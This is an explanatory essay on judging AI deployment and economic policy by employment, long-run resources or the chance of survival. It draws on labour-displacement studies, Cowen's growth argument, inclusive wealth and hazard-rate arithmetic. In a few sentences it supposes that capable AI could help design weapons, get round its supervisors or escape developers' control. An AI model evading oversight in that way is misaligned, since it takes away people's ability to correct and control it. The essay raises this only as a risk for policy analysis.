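# Judging AI deployment and economic policy by long-run resources and survival instead of employment

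## Three things an AI policy can be judged by: jobs, resources and survival

Governments and companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) decide which AI systems people may use, where, how soon and under what conditions. Public debate about these deployment choices often focuses on jobs. Some economists and philosophers consider instead how the choices affect the resources people will have in the long run and whether civilisation will survive.

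Officials who agree on every fact about an AI policy can still reach different decisions if they judge it by different standards. Suppose a government must decide whether AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own, may take over all software maintenance in the country next year, including for banks, hospitals and the power grid. An official who looks at jobs will want to refuse, or at least spread the change over many years, because a whole occupation would otherwise disappear in twelve months. One who looks at how well off the country will be in 2060 will probably want to say yes at once, because software would get cheaper and many capable people would be free to do something else. A third, who worries mainly about catastrophe, will want to know what agents with standing access to the power grid could do if their developers lost control of them or somebody stole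 them. She might allow a weak system immediately but hold back the strongest until testers have had a year with it.

Real disputes rarely involve all three at once. New California regulations let companies seek permits to test and deploy driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. The Teamsters union sued, and it estimates that around 400,000 people could eventually lose their jobs, according to Bonk (2026) in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) calls the lawsuit "obstructionist" and sees the trucks as the next step in technological progress that the union once helped along. The dispute is between jobs and resources. Survival is hardly at issue, since software that only steers trucks is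 unlikely to end civilisation.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, by contrast delayed training its next model, according to a November 2026 report, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the delay at six weeks or more in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). His main reasons are the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Employment and output are not among his main reasons.

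### Employment figures

Employment figures are the unemployment rate, the share of adults in work, and counts of jobs lost or created. They are published often and most people understand them, but they can conflict. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can improve while the share of adults in work falls.

Governments do use employment to guide AI policy. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that guidelines issued by China's State Council in October 2026 call for a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI and for early warning of those risks. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* adds that AI will be directed first to sectors with labour shortages or hazardous work, while officials manage its "scope, pace, and intensity" in labour-intensive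 industries. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) describes a bill, awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026, that would make private employers report how AI affects the workforce.

One problem with such counts is that it is hard to tell whether AI caused a job loss. New York began asking employers to disclose on their mass-layoff notices whether AI or automation was a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025) reports that no employer had said it was by October 2025, although a recruiting firm had tracked about 17,000 job losses that year attributed to AI or automation. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in remarks published by the National Law Review that it is ambiguous when AI has contributed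 to a cut because most AI tools make workers more productive rather than replace them outright.

Even perfectly accurate employment figures would leave out what the work produces. In a country where nearly everyone farms by hand to stay alive, unemployment may be very low, but output and living standards are low too. The figures also leave out people who are not born yet, and they could be excellent the month before a catastrophe.

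A rule that protects an occupation can also have a purpose other than saving jobs. Illinois bars AI from making therapeutic decisions but lets licensed therapists use it for administrative and support work. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from the state's licensing department (IDFPR), presents the law as protection for patients. That reason would no longer apply if AI therapy were shown to be safer than human therapy, but a concern for therapists' jobs still would.

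### Long-run resources

Long-run resources are what people decades or more from now will be able to consume and use, including health, knowledge and natural assets. The concept is broader than gross domestic product, which measures a single year's output. A country can raise this year's output by felling its forests and leave later generations with fewer resources.

Budget savings are also a poor measure of long-run resources. *Can AI Replace Government Jobs?* (Reid, 2026) reports that the Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs, roughly 15% of the total, with the help of AI, and so save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. Neither figure measures the plan's effect on long-run resources, which depends on whether public services still work afterwards and whether the money and the people go on to do something of lasting use.

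Total resources also don't show how resources are distributed. The total could triple while a tenth of the population ends up with nothing, so one may want to add a condition of resource sufficiency, meaning that everyone has at least a stated minimum, now and later. The condition includes "now" because judging a policy only by resources in 2060 would leave out a bad decade in the 2030s. The benefits of work besides pay, such as standing or company, are included only if somebody decides to count them as resources.

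### The chance of survival

The last yardstick is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why extinction alone is too narrow a definition. It leaves out disasters that some people would survive, such as a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small remnant subsists and advanced civilisation never returns, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, or a change in climate that permanently and massively cuts the number of people the Earth can support. Extinction also counts only if it is premature, since humanity must die out eventually, if only because the universe runs down.

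Definitions of existential catastrophe differ, so two people who each put the risk at 10% may have different events in mind. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a talk to an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) define it as an event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. A permanent dictatorship whose subjects lead poor but bearable lives would not count under that definition, but it would under the wider one that Greaves favors.

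Risk builds up over time, so it helps to state it as a hazard rate, the probability per year that a catastrophe happens given that none has happened yet. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 40 years without a catastrophe is 0.99^40, or about 67%. This is higher than the 60% left by subtracting 1% forty times, because each year's 1% applies only to the chance that remains. The economist Charles Jones (2023) gives this example in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where he writes it as e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 0.67 and says he made up the 1% for illustration. At 2% a year, the chance of getting through the same 40 years is about 45%.

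A constant hazard rate, however small, eventually drives the probability of survival toward zero. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting a century is about 37%, and the chance of lasting five centuries is less than 1%. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall fast enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner express this through cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. If cumulative risk is X, the probability of surviving forever is e^(−X), which is above zero only when X is finite. If the hazard rate starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth every year, cumulative risk is 0.2 and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is about 82%.

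This measure leaves out almost everything short of final collapse. A war that kills a hundred million people, and from which the world recovers, counts only to the extent that it makes such a collapse more likely, and the same is true of a century of avoidable poverty. The measure is also harder to apply than employment figures, because nobody can observe the probability of survival, and survival so far does not by itself show whether the risk was low or the world was lucky.

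### Why resources and survival go together

Jones argues that the benefits and dangers of AI are correlated. AI might raise living standards by more than electricity did, and if it does, it is also more likely to be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A system that can do the work of thousands of good scientists could speed up medicine, but the same ability would help it design a weapon or get round the people supervising it. A system too weak to do that kind of harm is probably also too weak to produce such large economic gains. A forecast that counts on enormous gains from AI should therefore not assume that AI stays harmless.

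Amodei, who both sells AI and warns about it, takes a similar view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to speed up economic growth greatly and holds that the risks are serious because AI is so powerful. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, since the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. This is compatible with the correlation, because power makes large risks possible and safeguards affect how much of that risk people actually run. The conditions attached to a deployment can therefore matter as much as the decision whether to deploy at all.

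Resources are also worth nothing to a civilisation that does not survive, so a forecast of them should be multiplied by the chance of survival. That calculation alone does not settle how much risk to accept. If a policy doubles resources and cuts the chance of survival from 90% to 60%, expected resources still rise, from 0.9 to 1.2 times the starting level. Most people would reject this policy, presumably because twice the income does not make a life twice as good. The results of Jones's models depend heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

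### Choosing when the goals conflict

Some options can be ruled out before anyone decides which goal matters more. Here are three hypothetical ways to release a powerful AI system, with long-run resources measured on a scale where a world without the system scores 100.

| Option | Long-run resources | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 200 | 90% |
| Staged release with testing | 150 | 98% |
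| Slow licensing without testing | 130 | 95% |

Staged release beats slow licensing on both goals, so slow licensing is dominated. A choice is dominated if another choice is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Neither staged release nor releasing at once dominates the other, because each is better on one goal. These two choices form the Pareto frontier, the set of choices that are not dominated.

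Whether one policy dominates another depends on which goals are in the table. If we add employment and suppose that slow licensing keeps the most people in their jobs, slow licensing is no longer dominated. Much of the disagreement about AI policy may be of this kind, with one side dismissing a loss as pure waste because it doesn't count a goal that the other side thinks requires that loss.

A policymaker has to choose between the options on the frontier and can do so in several ways. One is to maximise a single goal and accept whatever results for the other. Immediate release maximises resources, and staged release maximises survival. Another is to maximise resources subject to a limit on risk. If the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is 5%, immediate release is ruled out because its probability is 10%, and staged release is the better of the two remaining options. The choice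 then depends on the limit. With a limit of 12%, immediate release is best. With a limit of 1%, no option in the table qualifies, so the policymaker has to find a new option or give up the limit.

The remaining method is to weight both goals and add them up. Immediate release offers 50 more points of resources, and staged release offers 8 more percentage points of survival, so the two tie when one percentage point of survival is worth 6.25 points of resources. Anyone who values survival more than that should prefer staged release. With weights, a large enough gain can justify any level of risk, including one that a limit would rule out. But weights also distinguish between a 4% risk and a 1% risk, which a limit treats as equally acceptable if both fall below it.

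These yardsticks and methods give four rules for ranking deployment choices. The first is to protect jobs by choosing the option that leads to the best employment figures. The second is to build long-run resources by choosing the option that leaves people decades from now with the most to consume and use, whether humans or machines do the work. The third, which is more cautious, is to discard every option whose probability of catastrophe is above a set limit, then choose the remaining option that builds the most resources. The fourth is to set a value on each percentage point in the probability of survival and accept extra risk whenever the gain in resources is worth more.

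## The case for judging AI policy by jobs

The case for protecting jobs rests on what paid work does for workers. Most working-age households live mainly on wages, and many Americans also get their health insurance through an employer. A job also gives people standing among their neighbours and a reason to get up at a fixed hour. Those who put jobs first doubt that a government payment could supply either. *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age*, an essay in Democracy Journal, opposes handing out the revenue from AI in equal shares, as a universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) would. It proposes spending the money on new jobs that are meaningful to workers and the people they help.

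Voters can also check a promise about jobs within a year or two, because statisticians publish the unemployment rate every month. By contrast, a minister who says that AI will make the country rich by 2060 will have left office long before anyone can check.

Cheaper software benefits nearly everyone a little, while the losses fall on particular people, such as the staff of one call centre. Economists often count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but the call centre staff may reasonably ask whether anyone actually will compensate them. The public seems to share this concern. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, cites an October 2026 poll in which nearly 80% of Americans called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important.

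### What happens to people who lose their jobs

The best evidence for the jobs-first view comes from economists who followed workers for years after mass layoffs. Employers choose whom to dismiss, so a worker who is dismissed individually may already have been struggling. This is less likely when a firm lays off a large part of its workforce at once.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, used Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings records from 1974 to 1986 to compare workers who left firms that had shrunk by 30% or more with similar workers who kept their jobs. The displaced workers had all spent at least six years with the same employer. Over the long term, they earned an average of 25% less per year than they would have if they had kept their jobs, and the gap had not closed six years later. Their earnings began to fall before they lost their jobs.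 The losses were large even among those who found new jobs at similar firms.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. Among men with long service at their employer, the death rate in the year after a job loss was 50% to 100% higher than otherwise expected. The increase shrank with time but was still 10% to 15% after twenty years. If it lasted for life, a man who lost his job at forty would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Most of that loss would come from the smaller increase in old age, when death rates are much higher, because few men die at forty even at twice the usual rate.

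Unemployment harms wellbeing beyond the loss of pay. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) used repeated surveys of working-age men in West Germany to compare each man's life satisfaction in and out of work. Unemployment lowered it a great deal, and lost income explained much less of the fall than everything else about being unemployed. *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (Lucas, Clark and colleagues, 2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany over 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs had not fully regained their earlier satisfaction even after returning to work.

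*Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933), a study of an Austrian village after its one large factory had closed, gives some idea of what "everything else" includes. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many books from the library as before.

These studies show that losing a job can do lasting harm, but not that a government should have preserved the old jobs, because they compare people who lost work with people who kept it rather than countries that adopted a technology with countries that refused it. Many of the Pennsylvania workers also lost their jobs in a deep recession, while the state's heavy industry was collapsing. AI might do more harm than that if it lowers the value of the same skills everywhere at once, or less if the rest of the economy is growing fast enough to hire people.

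Workers lose much more when they are laid off in a weak job market. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) estimated that men with several years at their employer lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of earnings over the rest of their careers if a mass layoff came when national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. The same number of layoffs may therefore do much less damage spread over ten good years than over two bad ones. This is an argument for controlling the pace of displacement, a more modest aim than preventing it.

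### The unemployment rate as a trigger

Anthropic, which sells AI models that may displace some workers, built its proposals for US policy around employment. Its June 2026 *Economic Policy Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts measures into three tiers by how high unemployment has risen. Anthropic chose the unemployment rate as the main trigger because the rate is widely understood, regularly measured and directly related to the health of the labour market. It proposes three steps before any of the tiers: better statistics, including reports from AI companies on how customers use their systems; a small government unit to track AI's effects sector by sector; and modern computer systems for paying unemployment benefits, since the pandemic overwhelmed many states' systems.

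| Unemployment rate | Measures Anthropic proposes |
|---|---|
| About 5%, with workers changing jobs rapidly | Investment accounts for all Americans; wage insurance; easier entry to licensed occupations; tax credits for firms that move workers into new roles instead of dismissing them; training grants; better job matching |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits that start automatically; help for workers in the hardest-hit industries; monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out and to new workers who cannot find a job; rules and incentives that slow displacement |
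| Above historical peaks | Still longer benefits, moving towards one common level; larger wage insurance; wider basic relief; public spending on jobs that people do for other people; research into new taxes, basic income and public stakes in AI companies |

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one. Anthropic reports that it raised employment in the United States, but that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic also concedes that the tax credits could keep unproductive firms in business. The investment accounts would not help someone who loses a job soon. They are in the first tier because their value compounds, so they have to start before people need the money.

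Anthropic gives no number for the third tier. For comparison, the highest monthly US unemployment rate since the Second World War was 14.8%, in April 2020, and estimates for the Great Depression reach about 25%. Anthropic is also less sure of its answers for this tier, and names possible taxes (on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI) without endorsing any.

Most of these measures help workers after AI has changed their jobs, without restricting how AI is used. The exception is in the 10% tier, where Anthropic would support regulating how fast firms displace workers. The rules would have to bind every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose its market to the others. Employment would then determine how firms deploy AI as well as the size of benefits.

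Protecting jobs also stops being a goal of the framework if the demand for human labour falls permanently. Anthropic thinks some of the earlier measures could then make matters worse, because they reinforce the link between having a job and having an income, and it expects to phase those out. In this worst case, high unemployment would still trigger the response, but the main aim would be to give people an income without a job.

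In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the essay he published alongside the framework, Amodei explains why the framework's costs might be acceptable. Governments have usually had to weigh help for the poor against growth, which was fragile and hard to achieve. He suspects that powerful AI will make growth easy and sharing it hard. If so, a policy that slows job loss but makes the economy less efficient gives up some growth when the country will soon have plenty of it. The argument depends on that growth. If AI displaces many workers while adding only modestly to output, there will be less money to pay for the inefficiency.

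Amodei holds that people displaced by AI will need an income and a source of meaning, and that meaning is ultimately more important. He notes that people still devote their lives to chess, though machines play it better. He does not think policy can supply meaning directly, but he wants it to slow job loss so that society has time to work out what people might live for. However, his proposals would not let the government block a model over job loss, only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that speeds up those dangers.

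A bill in Congress also uses unemployment as a trigger. Under a draft Senator Ron Wyden released in October 2026, unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reaches 8.5%, according to Blake. The national rate was last that high in 2020. The current standard is up to 26 weeks. Other parts of the bill would apply at any level of unemployment. The U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75% of a worker's earnings, up to a state maximum. That maximum could not be lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. A worker who had earned $1,500 a week would qualify for $1,125, but she would get $1,000 if the state's average wage were also $1,500 and its maximum were as low as the bill allows.

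Displaced workers could also get up to 26 extra weeks of support while they retrain, and people outside the ordinary system, such as gig workers, would get an allowance. Wyden would tax data centres to help pay for assistance to workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Blake thinks the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Senate.

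Longer benefits help more when workers can expect to return to their old occupation. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that Congress designed unemployment insurance to replace income temporarily, not to support workers through a permanent change in the economy. A year of payments helps an accountant who will find accounting work again after a recession much more than one who can't because firms no longer hire accountants.

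### Rules that stop replacement and rules that do not

People call many different laws "job protection", but few of them stop an employer from replacing anybody. *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, distinguishes four kinds of policy. "Brakes" slow the automation of work, without necessarily discouraging the use of AI. "Steers" push employers and workers towards choices that leave workers less vulnerable. "Buffers" reduce the harm after it happens, as unemployment benefits do. "Shifts" change the role of paid work itself, for example through a shorter working week or a public fund that owns part of the AI industry.

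Only the strictest limits on AI forbid replacing workers. Besides its law on AI therapy, Illinois bars colleges from using AI in place of community college faculty, and California law defines such faculty as human. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would do the same for other workers, including truck drivers and journalists. Several states also require human judgment when an algorithm helps to make a sensitive decision, such as whether a health insurer will pay for a treatment. Those rules don't limit job cuts, so an insurer that used to employ twenty reviewers could comply with one.

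Some bills would let employers replace workers but make it more expensive. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that do so, or withholding subsidies from them.

Other rules mostly produce information. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work on 30 September 2026. According to the Associated Press' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), employers will have to notify workers in writing if AI is responsible for a mass layoff. They may not rely on AI to decide to fire someone, or use biometric data to predict a worker's emotional state. A company can obey these laws and still replace a whole department with software. In Congress, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Warner's office, would build shared public datasets on how AI is changing work.

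The remaining bills would fund help for people after they lose their jobs. Many of the proposals in Congress are for training, as CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would make the AI industry pay for training and a stronger safety net. The president of the Teamsters, the union suing California over driverless trucks, praises the bill in *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Kelly's office. The two positions are consistent, since the union may want money for its members in case it fails to keep the trucks off the road. Senator Chris Van Hollen would go further and create paid jobs for the long-term unemployed, a group that Brown (2026), in *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, puts at 2 million.

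These differences should matter a good deal to anyone who judges AI policy strictly by employment. A law that bars AI from teaching college classes directly protects teachers' jobs. A notice protects jobs only if the prospect of bad publicity changes an employer's mind, and a benefit payment leaves the number of jobs roughly unchanged, apart from the effect of the spending it supports.

### What the job figures show

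Fortune (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, concluded in July that AI had not yet significantly affected the American labour market. But the unemployment rate counts jobless people who are looking for work, regardless of why they are jobless. If AI removed 300,000 office jobs while the construction of data centres added 300,000 others, the rate might not move. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but settled for a café job counts as employed.

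Employers can also shrink an occupation by not hiring into it. Brookings asks whether firms still offer certain jobs as often as they used to, especially entry-level jobs for young people. Layoff counts don't include these "missing jobs", so economists have to estimate them by comparing employment today with what it would have been otherwise.

Any such estimate depends on how far the old trend would have continued, and assuming a slightly flatter trend can remove many of the missing jobs from the estimate. Even a real shortfall would not show that AI caused it. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to almost 5% between March 2022 and April 2023, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so office hiring might have slowed even without AI.

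The most direct count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps companies with layoffs and adds up the cuts employers announce. For 2025, the last full year, it attributed about 55,000 of roughly 1.2 million announced cuts to AI. More than half of the AI cuts came in October, so a few large announcements can dominate the total. The count also relies on the reasons employers give. A company that hired too many people may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient, while one that fears bad publicity may avoid mentioning AI. The count also omits jobs that employers never advertise.

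Causes are easiest to identify when an effect is large and sudden. In its research on labour-market impacts, Anthropic gives the example of the pandemic, when unemployment jumped within weeks and few other explanations were plausible. If AI spreads gradually, its effects will be hard to separate from those of tariffs, oil prices and consumer confidence. Brookings warns that even the trackers designed to measure AI's effects on jobs use indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations where AI could do much of the work.

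Comparing workers who face otherwise the same conditions gives better evidence about AI than any of the national totals. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses payroll records to compare occupations that AI affects more and less, controlling for other changes at each employer. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 still fell in the most exposed occupations relative to the others. This measures only a difference between groups, though, and some of the young people who would have become programmers may have found other work.

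### What employment leaves out

A more basic objection is that work is an input, something a society uses up to get what it wants. A county that pays 200 clerks to retype forms that software could read has the same employment as a county that pays 200 people to look after the elderly, but the second also gets the care. A government that ranks policies only by employment has no reason to prefer the second county. In a richer country, the clerks might lose nothing from the change. Past automation has destroyed many occupations without leaving most people out of work in the long run.

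Rules that reserve work for certain people can even reduce employment. About 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate, and Anthropic cites evidence that licensing requirements lower employment and raise prices without a matching benefit. That evidence concerns rules that keep out other humans, so it may not apply fully to rules that keep out AI. But both kinds of rule affect customers similarly. If only a human may do the work, it costs more, so customers buy less of it and have less to spend on what other people sell.

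Employment can also stay high while workers do badly. Suppose a translator charges $300 for a document, and then AI produces a nearly equivalent translation for $20. She may keep working by correcting the AI's drafts at $60 each. She still has a job, so the unemployment rate doesn't change, but she earns less unless she can do five times as many documents. If this happened across most occupations, wages could collapse with nearly everyone at work. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that people may keep their jobs while the pay, security and quality of the work get worse. It therefore wants governments to watch wages, underemployment, the share of people in the labour force and labour's share of national income, as well as unemployment.

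Some defenders of jobs propose a better measure than the number of people employed. Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that helps a nurse do some of a doctor's work would qualify, but one that turns a translator into a low-paid proofreader would not, even though both workers stay employed. A government that used this test would look at changes in wages and at what workers can produce.

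### Employment as a warning signal

Many who use employment figures would say they treat them as a warning sign, as a doctor treats a patient's temperature, and never meant them as the goal. On this view, a sharp rise in unemployment is a sign that many people are losing income, health and routine, and a reason for the government to look into the cause and help them. Anthropic uses the unemployment rate in roughly this way.

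How well the reply works depends on what the alarm triggers. If it triggers benefit payments, it hardly matters whether AI or an oil shock caused the unemployment, because people who have lost their wages need money either way. The cause matters a great deal if the alarm triggers restrictions on AI, since an ordinary recession could push unemployment to 10% and lead the government to slow down a technology that had little to do with it. None of the published figures isolates AI's effect, which is a small problem for Wyden's benefits but a much larger one for a rule that would let unemployment set the pace of deployment.

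Unemployment also rises late. The American labour force is about 170 million people, so an unemployment rate of 10% would mean about ten million more people out of work than in June 2026. By then many firms would have reorganised around AI and would be unlikely to rehire their old staff. If AI put 1.5 million people out of work, the rate would rise by less than one point. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* explores several possible futures. In those where AI raises growth to as much as twice the normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range, so a government that waited for an unusual rate would see no sign of a problem.

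Policy can also make unemployment a less reliable warning. Tax credits that reward firms for keeping workers hold unemployment down, as they should, but they also hide how much of the work AI has taken over. The unemployment rate might then never reach the level that triggers the next round of help. This is a good reason to base policy triggers on several measures at once, with wages among the first to add.

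People who think work is good in itself may feel that the reply concedes too much, since job losses would no longer be a cause for alarm once the government replaced the lost income. The German surveys partly support them, because money explained so little of the unhappiness. But Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they still had no job. Much of the harm seems to come from being without a job at an age when everyone expects you to have one. That expectation might weaken in a country where few people worked, but probably not fast enough to help a 45-year-old who loses her job next year.

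## The case for judging AI policy by long-run resources

People who judge AI policy by long-run resources can accept all the findings of the mass-layoff studies and still say that a government should aim at what people will have rather than how many have jobs. If software can do the work and people have some other way to get a share of what it produces, a country can lose many jobs without anyone going short. This standard also covers people who will be adults in 2080, whose resources will probably depend more on the knowledge, equipment and natural assets they inherit than on this decade's unemployment rate.

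Over such long periods, small differences in growth rates lead to very large differences in income. An income that grows by 1% a year for a century ends up 2.7 times as high, while one that grows by 2% a year ends up 7.2 times as high. If a country gave up one percentage point of growth every year, people would barely notice at first, since a household on $60,000 would be only about $600 short after a year. After a hundred years, their incomes would be little more than a third of what they could have been.

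That sum applies only to policies that lower growth year after year, and many AI rules cause a delay instead. Suppose a licensing rule postpones the gains from a technology by one year, and growth then continues as before. Income in each later year is what it would have been a year earlier without the rule. At 2% growth, this is a permanent loss of about 2%, which is large but doesn't compound. Anyone who cites a century of lost growth against a rule has to show that the rule would keep slowing growth.

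### Cowen's argument for growth

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a moral argument for growth in his 2018 book *Stubborn Attachments*. In a summary of the book, Cowen (2019) asks how to weigh a policy's benefits to some people against its harms to others. He argues that the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is large. Life in Denmark today, for example, is much better for virtually everyone than it was in 1930. If the much richer society is better, we have reason to make the choices that lead to it, and over several generations those are the choices that raise sustainable growth. Cowen gives the example that if the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the same standard of living as Mexicans.

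The argument also works only if future people count. Economists often discount future benefits, and at 5% a year a benefit 200 years away is worth about one 17,000th of the same benefit today. If lives were discounted at that rate, saving one person now would be better than saving 17,000 people in 200 years. Cowen accepts discounting money, such as a payment a firm expects in twenty years, but he thinks wellbeing should not matter less just because it comes later.

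Tyler Cowen's measure of wealth, which he calls "Wealth Plus", is broader than GDP. The extracts from *Stubborn Attachments* on sive.rs define it as the total value produced over a period, including leisure time, household production and environmental amenities. If AI let everyone produce the same output in four days instead of five, GDP would stay the same but Wealth Plus would rise.

The Cato Institute's review of Cowen's *Stubborn Attachments* expresses doubt that people could agree on what Wealth Plus means. It cites Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining individual rankings into a single social ranking can satisfy a few modest conditions at once. This is a serious problem when a policy brings a little more money and a little less free time. It matters less for Cowen's large comparisons, such as Denmark now and in 1930, because the country has gained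 on almost every count. But most decisions about AI deployment are closer to the small trade-off between money and free time.

Cowen puts limits on the pursuit of growth. Some human rights hold even when violating them would make a country richer. Growth must also be sustainable, which for him includes protecting the environment. He supports redistribution only up to the point where it maximises sustainable growth. A programme against malnutrition would pass that test, but a generous lifelong payment to displaced office workers might not.

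In Conversations with Tyler's *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), Cowen explains that earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk. He cut that material because other books had covered the subject, not because he had changed his mind. He thinks growth and stability usually go together, since a country that stays poor cannot defend itself. But he does not favour rushing every powerful technology. When Wiblin asked about using genetic engineering to redesign human personalities, Cowen called it possibly more important than nuclear weapons and said people should probably be "more worried than cheering".

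Cowen thinks the weakest point of his book is that progress may not last. The extracts cite a database of sixty civilisations that lasted about 400 years on average. If gains tend to fade, giving something up today to make the world richer in 2200 may achieve nothing.

### Measuring what people leave behind

Like GDP, Wealth Plus measures what a society produces in a period, so it can rise while the society uses up the things it depends on. The economists Partha Dasgupta, Karl-Göran Mäler and Kenneth Arrow helped develop a measure that addresses this problem by adding up what a society owns, usually called inclusive or comprehensive wealth. In *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012) include machines and buildings, human skills, natural assets, health and technological change.

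Tonnes of fish and years of schooling don't add up by themselves, so each stock needs a weight:

Inclusive wealth = p₁K₁ + p₂K₂ + p₃K₃ + …

Each K is the amount of one stock, and each p is that stock's shadow price, which is how much one more unit would add to wellbeing, summed over everyone now and later. A market price often differs from the shadow price. For example, a wetland that protects a town from floods may sell for very little.

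Suppose the people of an island build five fishing boats in a year and, by overfishing, reduce the stock of fish by 40 tonnes. A boat has a shadow price of 10, and a tonne of fish left in the sea has a shadow price of 2. The boats add 50 and the lost fish subtract 80, so inclusive wealth falls by 30, even though the large catch and the boatbuilding probably raise GDP. The prices also depend on each other, since another boat is worth less as the fish run out.

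A rise in inclusive wealth means that future people can be better off, because of how economists define the prices used to calculate it. If each price is the wellbeing that one more unit of a stock would add, then multiplying the change in each stock by its price and adding the results gives the change in total wellbeing, at least when the changes are small. But a rise doesn't guarantee that future people will be better off, since later generations might waste what they inherit. The total could also rise because people in 2100 gain a lot while people in 2040 lose a little. And if the population grows faster than wealth, each person has less, so wealth per head is a better measure.

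Arrow and colleagues applied the method to the United States, China, Brazil, India and Venezuela. Natural resources shrank considerably, but in every country except Venezuela a large increase in human capital made up for the loss. They also found that "health capital" was very large relative to the other stocks, so its growth strongly affects whether wealth per head rises. An AI system that helped researchers cure a common cancer might therefore do more for inclusive wealth than one that made every office in the country more efficient.

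The method also captures some effects of AI that GDP misses. A new data centre counts as capital, but its chips will be obsolete in a few years, so the same money spent on something durable could add more to wealth. If software can do accounts, accountants' skills lose much of their value, even though the accountants are as skilled as before. A complete calculation would include both that loss and the gain from cheaper accounting.

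### A floor, and a future in which it holds

Inclusive wealth is a total, so it doesn't show who has too little, and in practice it also leaves out the chance that civilisation ends. Resource sufficiency can cover both if one measures it as the probability that civilisation survives and everyone stays above a stated floor over a stated period. This equals the chance that civilisation survives multiplied by the chance that everyone stays above the floor if it does.

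Official statistics cover parts of resource sufficiency. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* and the UN Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report* estimate produced, human and natural capital for many countries, but they don't estimate the probability that everyone will stay above a floor. The World Bank also counts roughly 800 million people in extreme poverty, living on less than $3 a day, but that figure describes only the present. To estimate resource sufficiency, an official would have to combine such data with forecasts of poverty and of existential catastrophe, and the forecasts would be the least reliable part.

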